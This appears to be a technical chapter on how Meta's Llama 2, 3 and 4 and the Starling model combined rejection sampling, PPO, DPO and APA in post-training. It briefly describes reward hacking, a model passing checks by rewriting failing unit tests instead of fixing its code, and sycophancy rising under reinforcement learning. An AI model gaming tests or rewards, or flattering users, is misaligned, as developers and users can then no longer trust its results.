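For each version, Meta sampled K answers to every prompt from its most recent model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the top answer. A reader of Raschka's *LLM Training* reported from correspondence with the Llama 2 team that they did this offline, generating all the samples before ranking them and running SFT. Raschka took this to mean that the team collected samples once and updated the model once per version. If so, the whole project had only a handful of rounds, whereas the RAFT runs took 10 to 18, each on 2,048 prompts.

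The paper doesn't state which value of K Meta used. Such omissions are typical of rejection sampling. The *Rejection Sampling* chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF ranks it among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning.

The team sampled up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotted the average maximum and average median reward. As the number of samples grew, the median stayed flat and the maximum kept rising. The team reads the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. Fine-tuning may not achieve all of that gain. The RAFT models, for example, ended well below the reward that best-of-n sampling had reached before any training. The gap is also measured by the reward model, and with more samples, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to owe its score to a reward-model error. Returns also diminish. Under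 Dong and colleagues' bound, for example, going from 10 samples to 100 raises the largest possible gain by only 41%.

Meta's team contrasts the two methods as breadth against depth. Rejection sampling draws K answers per prompt from a fixed policy, while PPO draws one answer from a policy that the previous step has just updated. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations with a batch of 512 answers each, so the policy changed several hundred times over 102,400 to 204,800 answers. At K = 10, rejection sampling would use the same number of answers on 10,240 to 20,480 prompts, all with one unchanging policy.

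The team adds that because it updated its models iteratively, "the fundamental differences between the two RL algorithms are less pronounced". Repeated rounds of best-of-n compound, so each version of Llama 2-Chat added some depth. The amount is hard to estimate because SFT only partly reproduces the best-of-n distribution and Meta also changed the reward model between versions.

Meta trained its smaller models on the 70-billion-parameter model's selected answers, so one sampling job supplied training data for every size, and the small models learned from answers they would rarely have written themselves. Meta left the effect of this distillation to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether a 7-billion-parameter model would have done better or worse with its own best answers.

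### The best sampling temperature moved

A higher sampling temperature makes the K answers differ more, because it flattens the policy's distribution over the next token. The team plotted the maximum reward among N answers at different temperatures for the SFT model and an RLHF model. For the RLHF model, the best temperature when sampling 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3, above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert gives as typical. The team concludes that with a fixed compute budget, developers have to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

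The paper doesn't explain the shift, but a likely cause is that each round of selection concentrates the policy on answers like those already rewarded, so recovering the same variety takes a higher temperature. A second experiment suggests that this effect depends on the type of prompt. The team sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative prompts (such as a request for a poem) and 10 factual ones, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured variety by Self-BLEU, which scores how much the answers overlap. On creative prompts, raising the temperature produced more varied answers in every RLHF version, much as it did in the SFT model. On factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same answer regardless of temperature.

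A chat model should give the same answer each time it is asked for a country's capital, but this consistency leaves rejection sampling with little to choose from on such prompts. If nearly all of the K answers are the same, the best one is hardly better than the rest, and fine-tuning on it changes little. A single higher temperature for all prompts can't fix this, and Meta doesn't report setting temperatures by prompt type.

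### How V3 lost its rhymes

Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the previous one, so V3 learned only from V2's samples. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities got worse. The team read V3's output and found that V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines in poems.

From then on, Meta mixed in top-scoring samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. It reports that performance improved considerably and that the change effectively fixed the problem. However, it gives no figures and had found the problem by reading samples, so the episode is a useful warning but weak evidence of how well the remedy works. Meta also made other changes after V3, such as introducing Ghost Attention, which fine-tunes the model on its own answers so that it keeps following an instruction from the start of a conversation.

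The team suggests studying the causes of the forgetting but doesn't propose one. A passing remark in the section on temperature indicates that each new version started again from the base model instead of continuing from the previous one. If so, V3 didn't inherit V2's weights and could learn V2's abilities only to the extent that the selected answers showed them. The helpfulness score for a poem depends on much besides its rhymes, so the top answers could have contained few good rhymes and taught V3 little about rhyming. Samples from older versions would fill such gaps. This is a guess, but it would explain both the forgetting and why adding older samples helped.

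PPO can also lose qualities that the reward model doesn't score. But its KL penalty gives it some protection that plain SFT on selected answers lacks, because the penalty applies to changes whether or not they affect the reward.

### The PPO stage

For PPO, Meta had to combine two reward models into one number. It used a switch. If the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score R_s was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score, and otherwise it was the helpfulness score R_h:

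$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers. An answer below the threshold could not earn a good reward by being helpful, even on an ordinary prompt. The paper's formula uses one score or the other, although Raschka describes it as a linear combination of the two. Meta then reversed the sigmoid that had squeezed the scores between 0 and 1, and whitened the results by rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The team found the whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

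The KL coefficient β was 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 70-billion model and the 34-billion one, which Meta trained but did not release. Because the reward was whitened, at β = 0.005 an answer that has become 10 nats more probable than under the reference model loses only a twentieth of a standard deviation of reward. The team says the penalty improved stability and reduced reward hacking. Other settings must also have restrained the policy: a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, PPO's clipping threshold of 0.2, a single gradient step on each mini-batch of 64 answers, and early stopping based on held-out prompts.

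Each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on average for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run of 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours. Meta trained with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which splits a model's weights across many GPUs. This works well for SFT, where the model processes a whole answer in one pass. But generation needs a separate pass for every token, and the team found it about 20 times slower under FSDP, even with large batches and a cache of earlier computations. Meta therefore gathered the full weights on each node (a machine with several GPUs) once before generation, generated the batch, then freed the memory and returned to the split weights for the update. If generation accounts for half of the 330 seconds, the same run would have taken 8 to 16 days without this change.

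### What the evaluations show about PPO

The paper compares the SFT and RLHF versions by their win rate against ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. With Meta's own reward models as the judge, Llama 2-Chat was ahead of ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before any PPO. Because those reward models may favor the models trained on them, the paper also reports win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller there, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

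Most of the progress in the chart doesn't show how the two methods compare, because Meta also had more preference data and better reward models from one version to the next. After V3, it also added the older samples and Ghost Attention. The exception is the last step, where, as Raschka points out, the chart shows V5 both with and without PPO, and the version with PPO does better.

This is the paper's only direct evidence for PPO, and it shows just that running PPO on a checkpoint that had already been through rejection sampling improved on that checkpoint. The chart doesn't include a model that had another round of rejection sampling instead, so any further optimization might have produced the gain. It also doesn't include a model that went straight from SFT to PPO, which Raschka says he would be curious to see. In the panel judged by Meta's reward models, the comparison is partly circular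 because PPO trains directly on their scores. The GPT-4 panel is better evidence, but the paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap. With 584 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small difference in helpfulness could be noise.

The human evaluation doesn't settle the matter, because it compares Meta's finished models with other developers' models. Three annotators rated each pair of answers to over 4,000 prompts. Against ChatGPT, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate without ties was about 53%, noticeably lower than when GPT-4 judged the smaller prompt set. ChatGPT had received the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, and when the team removed it, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and the annotators agreed with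 one another less in the close comparisons, including the one with ChatGPT.

The team must have had more evidence than it published. It reports choosing among several ablations at each iteration, first by reward and then, for major versions, by human evaluation. To guard against reward hacking, it scored its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data, and it saw no divergence between the two reward models. It suspects that the iterative updates helped prevent divergence. But this check covers the whole pipeline, and the team doesn't report it separately for the PPO stage.

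### Why this order?

The team gives reasons based on each method's properties but doesn't explain the order in which it used them. It calls PPO the standard in the RLHF literature and describes rejection sampling as going one step further than earlier work that only reranked a model's answers. It also writes that reinforcement learning "proved highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". This doesn't favor PPO in particular, because the team classes both methods as reinforcement learning and is comparing them with training on human-written answers.

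The most convincing explanation is engineering. Rejection sampling needs only code that generates answers and code that runs SFT, and Meta had both. PPO at 70 billion parameters needed a training loop that switches between generating and updating hundreds of times, and Meta's first attempt at generation inside that loop was 20 times too slow. The team was also in a hurry. Scialom said in the podcast that it had rushed from the first Llama to the second, and that Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model, which had scored badly on safety, because investigating would have taken up to three more weeks. So it makes sense that Meta started with the method that already worked and built the harder one alongside it.

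The changing reward models may also have mattered. Meta kept retraining them as new comparisons arrived, and each retraining could shift the scale and spread of the scores. These shifts don't affect rejection sampling, but PPO's KL coefficient has to be balanced against the reward, which is why Meta whitened the scores. Because it added PPO late, Meta had to find that balance only for its last reward models, which were also its most accurate.

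PPO may also have been too risky while the reward models were weak, because it trains against the same reward model for hundreds of updates. The RAFT experiments give this explanation limited support, since weak reward models misled both methods there. But RAFT ran for many rounds, whereas a single selection step per version gives the policy less opportunity to exploit any one reward model's errors.

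Meta seems to have added PPO because rejection sampling had given most of the improvement it could. By V5 the policy's answers to many prompts had become similar, so sampling more of them helped less. PPO searches differently and can improve the policy through many small steps, even when no single batch contains an outstanding answer. The paper never gives this explanation, and the V5 comparison is consistent with it but doesn't test it. Llama 3 kept rejection sampling and replaced PPO with DPO, which suggests that Meta valued rejection sampling more.

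## Why did Llama 3 pair rejection sampling with DPO instead of PPO?

In July 2024, a year after Llama 2-Chat, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and described their training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Post-training again ran in rounds and used rejection sampling, but DPO replaced PPO. The team gives simplicity as its general reason. It wanted to keep the project manageable while training a far larger model than before, so it chose a conventional network architecture and avoided reinforcement learning algorithms, which it regarded as less stable and harder to scale.

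This is why the team dropped PPO. They needed two methods to replace it because of how each round worked.

### One of the six rounds

Each round began with new human comparisons. Annotators held conversations with Llama models and at each turn compared answers from two models, which Meta had trained on different data or with different recipes. They marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it by editing it or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked answers.

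The team discarded pairs in the bottom two categories. Such labels carry little information, as the near-ties in Llama 2's data had shown. The team also dropped the margin that Llama 2 had added to the reward model's loss, because it helped less as the data grew.

Meta then trained a reward model on all the remaining comparisons, old and new. The reward model started from the pretrained model, whereas Llama 2's reward models had started from chat checkpoints. Meta first used the reward model for rejection sampling, drawing between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt that annotators had written and keeping the one with the highest score. The answers usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but sometimes from the best checkpoint for a particular skill. For coding prompts, Meta used a "code expert", a branch of the model that it had pretrained further on a trillion tokens, more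 than 85% of them code.

Rejection sampling can only choose among the answers the model generates, and the Llama 3 team also adjusted how it generated them. In later rounds it added system prompts to steer answers toward a desired tone, style or format. For prompts in languages other than English, it first drew the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1. It used 0.6 in the final round because the model sometimes switched languages unnaturally at high temperatures. The Llama 2 team had favored much higher temperatures, but it had measured only the highest reward among the samples.

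The SFT set combined the winning answers with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data. These data needed a lot of cleaning. In early rounds they contained too many apologies and too many emoji and exclamation points, the latter being the kind of problem Dong and colleagues had met in the RAFT experiments. The team also scored each example with the reward model and by prompting a Llama 3 checkpoint to rate it. The two scores often disagreed, and combining them found more of the good examples than either alone, so the team kept an example if either score was high. It then trained the pretrained model on this mixture for 8,500 to 9,000 steps.

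The team then ran DPO with β = 0.1. It used mostly the newest batches of preference data, in which annotators had compared answers from the best recent models, because it wanted data close to the policy it was optimizing. Older batches compare answers that this policy would rarely write. The paper doesn't explain why the team still trained the reward model on all the batches, but a reward model has to judge answers of every quality, so old comparisons remain useful to it. At each stage, the team also averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings.

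DPO learned from the annotators' own choices, and the reward model only chose and filtered SFT examples, so its scores never entered the DPO stage. This gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than PPO would have, an advantage that Meta doesn't list among its reasons for the choice. However, every round needs new human comparisons. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert guesses from Llama 2's numbers and from rumors that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on preference data.

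Rejection sampling also connects the rounds. The team describes SFT as fine-tuning the pretrained model, apparently in every round. If so, each new round discards the weights that DPO produced in the last one and keeps only the old model's answers. Rejection sampling selects the best of these for the next SFT set, which passes on the previous round's gains. DPO then lets the model learn from bad answers too, which SFT on good answers can't do. On this reading the two methods complement each other, and PPO would have been an alternative only to DPO.

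The data mix points the same way.

| Type of data | Share of preference comparisons (%) | Share of SFT examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99 | 52.66 |
| Code | 6.93 | 14.89 |
| Multilingual | 5.19 | 3.01 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89 | 21.19 |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.14 |
| Long context | – | 0.11 |

More than four-fifths of the preference comparisons concerned general English, while reasoning, tools and code made up over a third of the SFT examples. DPO seems to have mainly shaped how the model converses, and SFT seems to have taught more of the specialized skills. The team also found that running DPO only on short conversations did not harm the model's handling of long documents, and suspects this is because DPO takes fewer optimizer steps than SFT.

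Meta reports the share of SFT data that came from rejection sampling only for the multilingual part, where it was 18.8%. Another 44.2% came from older language-processing datasets, 34.6% from translated reasoning problems and 2.4% from human annotators.

### Two changes to the DPO loss

Plain DPO caused two kinds of trouble, and the team changed the loss to deal with each.

A chat model's output contains formatting tokens as well as words. Header tokens mark who is speaking and where a message should go, and termination tokens mark the end of a turn. When the DPO loss included these tokens, the trained model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The Llama 3 team hypothesized that this happened because the chosen and rejected answers contain the same formatting tokens, so DPO pushes the same token in both directions. For example, the loss makes a termination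 token more likely after the chosen answer and less likely after the rejected one, although the two answers may end in much the same way. If the first effect is too strong, the model stops too early, and if the second is too strong, it runs on and repeats itself. The team therefore masked these tokens, leaving them out of the loss for both answers.

The other trouble was DPO's known tendency to let the chosen answer's probability fall as long as the rejected one's falls faster. The team added an ordinary SFT term on the chosen answer with a coefficient of 0.2. In the notation used for DPO earlier, the combined loss is

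$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x),$$

with the formatting tokens masked in the first term. In the bread example, the plain loss was the same in two cases, one with the chosen answer's log-probability up by 1 and the other with it down by 1. The new term separates them. The second now costs 0.4 more than the first, because the chosen answer is 2 nats less probable there. The team reports that the term also helped to keep the model's formatting in order.

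The formula assumes that the added term sums over the answer's tokens, but Meta gives only the coefficient, 0.2, and doesn't state whether the term is a sum or an average. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of β times the pair's weight, or 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A summed term would push with a strength of 0.2, four times as much, and turn this stage largely into more SFT. The answers in Meta's comparisons average 284 tokens, so an averaged term would push with a strength of about 0.0007, some 70 times less than DPO. Anyone copying the recipe has to decide which form to use before applying the coefficient. Meta also doesn't publish an ablation of either change, so nobody outside the team can tell how much each one helped.

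### The evidence that DPO did better

The Llama 3 team reports that it explored online algorithms "such as PPO" and found that DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The team gives no scores or compute figures for this comparison, and it doesn't say which model size or PPO settings it tested. The paper's summary of benchmark results lists an IFEval score of 88.6 for the finished 405-billion-parameter model but includes no PPO version for comparison.

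The claim that DPO needs less compute than PPO is plausible. At 405 billion parameters, the weights of PPO's four models could take up to 3.24 TB, compared with 810 GB for DPO with cached reference probabilities. PPO would also have to alternate between generating answers and updating the model, which had been difficult even for Llama 2. Rejection sampling also generates many answers, but it does so before training starts, when the team only needs to run the model efficiently. Meta more than doubled its sampling speed by storing the computation for each prompt once and sharing it among all the answers to that prompt. Rejection sampling also takes the same compute whether DPO or PPO follows it.

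The claim that DPO performed better is harder to judge. As in the RAFT experiments, a poor result for PPO could reflect weak tuning or a weak reward model as much as the method. DPO could plausibly do better on IFEval, because PPO teaches a model to follow a word limit only if the reward model gives lower scores to answers that break it. DPO trains directly on the annotators' judgments, though annotators miss such errors too. The Llama 3 team's experience is some evidence, since the team had more reason than most to get PPO working and had already done so for Llama 2, but it can't replace a controlled comparison with published numbers.

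Lambert quotes another reason from an unnamed member of the post-training team, who wrote that the simple loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best in the team's tests and was reproducible. It also let people working on coding, mathematics and other skills explore separately and feed their data into the same loop. A group that improves its math data can add it to the next SFT set without retuning anything. Under PPO, the same group might have to supply a reward signal for mathematics, and changing that signal could upset the balance between the reward and the KL penalty for everyone else.

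Lambert concludes that developers chose these algorithms mainly for simplicity, because their teams were still new and building modular systems. He thinks DPO scales more easily but online reinforcement learning has a higher performance ceiling. The team member differs on one point, claiming that the simple loop also performed best. Both can be true if a team needs a lot of engineering to reach that higher ceiling.

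Meta remained interested in preference data after dropping PPO. In 2023, Thomas Scialom still saw a case for having annotators write answers, but he later said he would spend his entire annotation budget on preferences, according to the same newsletter post. In the interview it quotes, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*, he added that Meta collected annotations with its largest model and that this improved the smaller models.

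### The four methods in the April announcement

The July account conflicts with an earlier one. On April 18, 2024, Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and described their post-training as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. It credited PPO and DPO with much of the improvement in reasoning and coding. Meta explained that a model struggling with a reasoning question will sometimes still write out the correct reasoning, so it can produce the right answer but doesn't reliably select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches it to select. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* and others soon repeated the list of methods. In Interconnects' *Llama 3*, Lambert called the workflow "wild" and pointed out that DPO was the only addition to Llama 2's methods.

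The two accounts most likely describe different models. The July paper uses the name "Llama 3", but it states that all its results are for Llama 3.1 and lists the April models as separate releases. The April models worked mainly in English, had a context window of about 8,000 tokens and couldn't use tools. The July models handled at least eight languages and 128,000 tokens and could call tools, so Meta had clearly post-trained them anew. Like the paper, Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes using SFT, rejection sampling and DPO in each round for the July models, and it doesn't mention PPO.

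Meta apparently used PPO for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models of April and had stopped by July. The timing fits the compute argument, because PPO would have needed so much compute for post-training the 405-billion-parameter model, which was still in pretraining in April. But Meta doesn't describe the change in these documents. The April announcement gives no order for the four methods and doesn't separate PPO's contribution from DPO's, so PPO may have played only a small part in the released models. The phrase "the Llama 3 recipe" is therefore ambiguous unless the release is named.

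### Where rejection sampling didn't help

Meta dropped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gain on tool-use benchmarks, and relied on human annotators instead. Llama 3 can call a search engine, a Python interpreter and the Wolfram Alpha computation service. When it uses these tools, it often writes several messages between one user message and the next, such as a search query and then an interpretation of the results, so annotators worked one message at a time. They picked the better of two candidates or, if both had major problems, edited one. The result became part of the conversation before the model wrote its next message.

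The team doesn't explain the lack of gain. The sampled answers may have been too similar for selection to help. In Meta's preference data, answers in the reasoning and tools category average 130 tokens, against 271 for general English, and a short call to a search engine can't vary as much as an essay. Llama 2's factual prompts had posed a similar problem. Or the step-by-step human data may already have been so good that selected samples had nothing to add.

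In coding, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and training it on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

Theory predicts about this much when nothing separates good answers from bad ones. If a policy trains on its own unselected samples, the average SFT gradient is

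$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Training then adds noise and no direction. Llama 3's SFT stage started from the pretrained model, where the gradient isn't zero, but the conclusion is similar, since the best that SFT can do with unselected samples is to reproduce the model that wrote them. Rejection sampling escapes this because the selection adds information. A smaller model escapes it because a stronger model's answers already contain information that the smaller one lacks.

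For the 405-billion-parameter model, the team got that information by running the code. It built about a million synthetic coding dialogues as follows:

1. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, so that the problems covered unusual topics as well as common ones.
2. It solved each problem, explaining its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter (a program that checks code for likely errors) examined the solution, and Llama 3 wrote unit tests, which ran together with the code in an isolated environment.
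4. If any check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.
5. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the SFT set.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. The team acknowledges that the checks are imperfect. One weakness is that the model could respond to a failed test by rewriting the test instead of repairing its code, so a passing dialogue doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. Meta doesn't publish benchmark scores from before and after it introduced execution feedback, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

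Some of the coding answers chosen by rejection sampling contained bugs. The Llama 3 team couldn't find them simply by running the answers, because many mixed prose with fragments of code, and some users had asked for pseudocode. Instead, it had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade each answer pass or fail on correctness and style, and kept only answers that passed both. Benchmark results then got worse, because the filter had mostly removed hard prompts, on which few answers were flawless. The team fixed this by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed. Selection later skewed Chaudhry's counting-puzzle data similarly, toward easy puzzles.

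For mathematics, Meta similarly sampled several step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept those that reached the known answer. This amounts to rejection sampling with an answer key in place of a preference-trained reward model. Since a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, Meta also trained reward models to evaluate the intermediate steps and used them to filter out faulty reasoning. On the hardest problems, it used these models to guide a tree search for valid solutions.

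### Llama 4 puts online reinforcement learning in the middle

Meta changed the recipe again for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's announcement of April 5, 2025, describes post-training for Llama 4 Maverick that began with light SFT, continued with online reinforcement learning and ended with light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of the public details, lists the same three stages.

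Meta's stated reason is that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model". Too much of either makes the model explore less during online reinforcement learning and lowers its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the answers it samples, so there is little to compare if heavy SFT has made those answers nearly identical. Xiong and colleagues saw a related loss of variety in their 2025 retest of RAFT.

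To loosen the constraint, Meta had Llama models grade the SFT data by difficulty, removed the more than 50% marked easy, and ran light SFT on the rest. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, Meta removed 95%. In the online stage, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it measured difficulty by sampling several answers to each prompt and checking how often the model succeeded, and it raised the difficulty as training went on. It also dropped prompts with zero advantage, meaning those where the answers scored no better or worse than expected, because the policy could learn nothing from them. A similar filter had helped REINFORCE in the retest by Xiong and colleagues.

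In Llama 4, DPO came last and had a smaller role than in Llama 3. Meta used it for corner cases in response quality, to balance reasoning ability with good conversation. The online RL stage had already finished, so DPO could not constrain it.

The Llama 3 team had objected that reinforcement learning was unstable, took a lot of compute and was hard to scale. For Llama 4, Meta worked on the last two problems. Its earlier training framework kept all the models in memory together. The new one ran asynchronously and could place models on separate groups of GPUs, with more hardware for the slower ones. Meta claims roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency over previous generations.

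The announcement is much less detailed than the Llama 3 paper. Meta calls the gain from harder prompts a "step change" but publishes no ablation of the new order, and it doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, state what supplied the rewards, or mention rejection sampling. Meta may still have used rejection sampling to build the SFT data, but the method can contribute less as that dataset shrinks, and the online stage serves much of the same purpose.

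## Why did Starling choose PPO-style training and RLHFlow iterative DPO?

Unlike Meta, most open projects could not pay annotators for new comparisons before every round, and two of them did post-training without annotators of their own. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in November 2023, was trained from GPT-4's rankings through online reinforcement learning. RLHFlow, a May 2024 project whose team included several of the RAFT researchers, trained a reward model on public preference data and used it for iterative DPO. Both teams used a reward model in place of people because it can score any number of new answers at little cost, but they used its scores differently.

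### Nectar and the K-wise loss

According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the Berkeley team's Nectar dataset contains 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, which GPT-4 ranked from best to worst. Each prompt's seven answers form 21 pairs, so the rankings give about 3.8 million comparisons.

Other open projects were already using GPT-4 in this way. For *Zephyr*, a 2023 model from Hugging Face, four language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 ranked the answers. The Zephyr team then paired the best answer with a random other one and trained on these pairs with DPO, without a reward model. The Starling team instead trained a reward model, berkeley-nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, on the full rankings. According to its model card, they built it by replacing the last layer of Llama 2-Chat 7B with a linear layer that outputs a single score.

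A ranking of K answers calls for a more general loss than the one for pairs. The K-wise loss treats the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on down to the last two. If y₁ is the answer ranked first and y_K the one ranked last, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

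and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. With K = 2 it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the bread example, seven answers remain without the worst one, F. The formula uses their scores to give D a 37% probability of ranking first, then B a 39% probability of ranking ahead of the other five, and so on. The ranking that follows the scores exactly has a probability of about 1%, compared with 0.02% for each of the 5,040 possible orders if all the scores were equal.

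A developer could also break each ranking into its 21 pairs and use the ordinary pairwise loss. But if GPT-4 wrongly puts a poor answer first, six of those pairs are wrong, and the pairwise loss counts them as six independent mistakes. The K-wise loss treats the whole ranking as a single observation with six steps.

### What APA changes in PPO

The Starling team trained its policy with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), starting from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Like PPO, APA samples answers, scores them and updates the policy, and it uses a critic to predict the reward. The advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction, and the last column of the bread table shows it for whole answers. APA differs from PPO in how the update uses the advantage.

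Write s for the prompt and the tokens so far, and a for the next token. APA defines a target policy

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where π_old is the policy that generated the answers and λ sets how strongly the policy should respond to the advantages. It has the same form as the exact solution from which DPO starts, but it applies to single tokens and uses advantages in place of rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, moves the policy toward this target by minimizing the squared error between log-probabilities, with Z(s) set to 1:

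$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APA}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2\right].$$

At the first step the policy still equals π_old, so the log-ratio is zero and APA's gradient, like PPO's, raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage. With PPO's usual clipping threshold of 0.2, this stops once a token's probability has risen by 20%, however large its advantage. Under APA the stopping point depends on the advantage. If we treat the eight bread answers as single tokens and set λ = 1, answer E, with an advantage of 0.2, should become 1.2 times as probable, while D, with 1.7, should become 5.5 times as probable. If D's probability rises further than that, APA's squared error lowers it, whereas PPO's clipped term only stops raising it.

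The APA paper proves that the exact minimizer of this loss is the target policy if π_old gives every token some probability. According to the paper, nobody had yet established convergence for PPO or for advantage-weighted regression, an older method that uses weighted SFT toward the same target. But setting Z(s) to 1 is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on λ. If the eight bread answers are equally likely under π_old, the target probabilities add up to about 1.9 at λ = 1, which no policy can reach. At λ = 10 they add up to 1.008.

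In the November 2023 model card *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues name APA as their method but don't explain the choice. A likely reason is that two of them, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, had co-written the APA paper that June. The data also favored an online method. Nectar's answers came from a variety of models, so DPO on Nectar would have trained OpenChat 3.5 on answers it might never have written, while a reward model trained on Nectar could grade OpenChat's own answers.

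### What reinforcement learning added to OpenChat 3.5

The model card compares Starling with the model it was trained from and with models that others had trained by DPO or PPO. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The version of AlpacaEval used here gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

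| Model | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | none | 7.81 | 88.51 | 64.3 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | APA | 8.09 | 91.99 | 63.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 61.4 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | DPO | 7.89 | 95.1 | not reported |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | PPO | 6.86 | 92.66 | 63 |

The top two rows give the fair comparison. APA training raised the MT-Bench score by 0.28 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 88.5% to 92.0%. Knowledge didn't improve, as expected from training that only rewards better answers, and The Decoder noted that the model remained weak in reasoning and mathematics.

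Starling scored 0.75 points above Zephyr on MT-Bench, but its starting model, OpenChat 3.5, was already 0.47 points ahead of Zephyr before APA training. The table therefore can't show whether APA beats DPO. That comparison would require a DPO run on OpenChat 3.5 with the same data. The card includes neither that run nor one with best-of-n sampling.

GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar and also graded both chat benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's particular preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues question whether the reinforcement learning step is worth its complexity when the feedback comes from an AI. Their doubt is reasonable, because a developer with access to GPT-4 could more simply have it write the answers and run SFT on them.

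*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), an outside study, compared two ways of using Starling's reward model by testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Starling was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat 3.5, the model it was trained from with reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling on OpenChat 3.5, sycophancy clearly fell as n grew. This could be because reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, to answers on which the reward model is less reliable. However, the researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the increase in Starling was marginal.

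In March 2024 the project moved to Nexusflow, a start-up, and released a second version. In *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report that they started from a newer OpenChat model, replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 34-billion-parameter one, and switched from APA to PPO. The new reward model was nearly five times as large as the policy, so PPO training had to hold 68 GB of reward-model weights in memory alongside 14 GB of policy weights. The MT-Bench score rose only from 8.09 to 8.12. They don't explain in the model card why they dropped APA, and because they made all three changes at once, it's impossible to tell from the scores how much PPO contributed.

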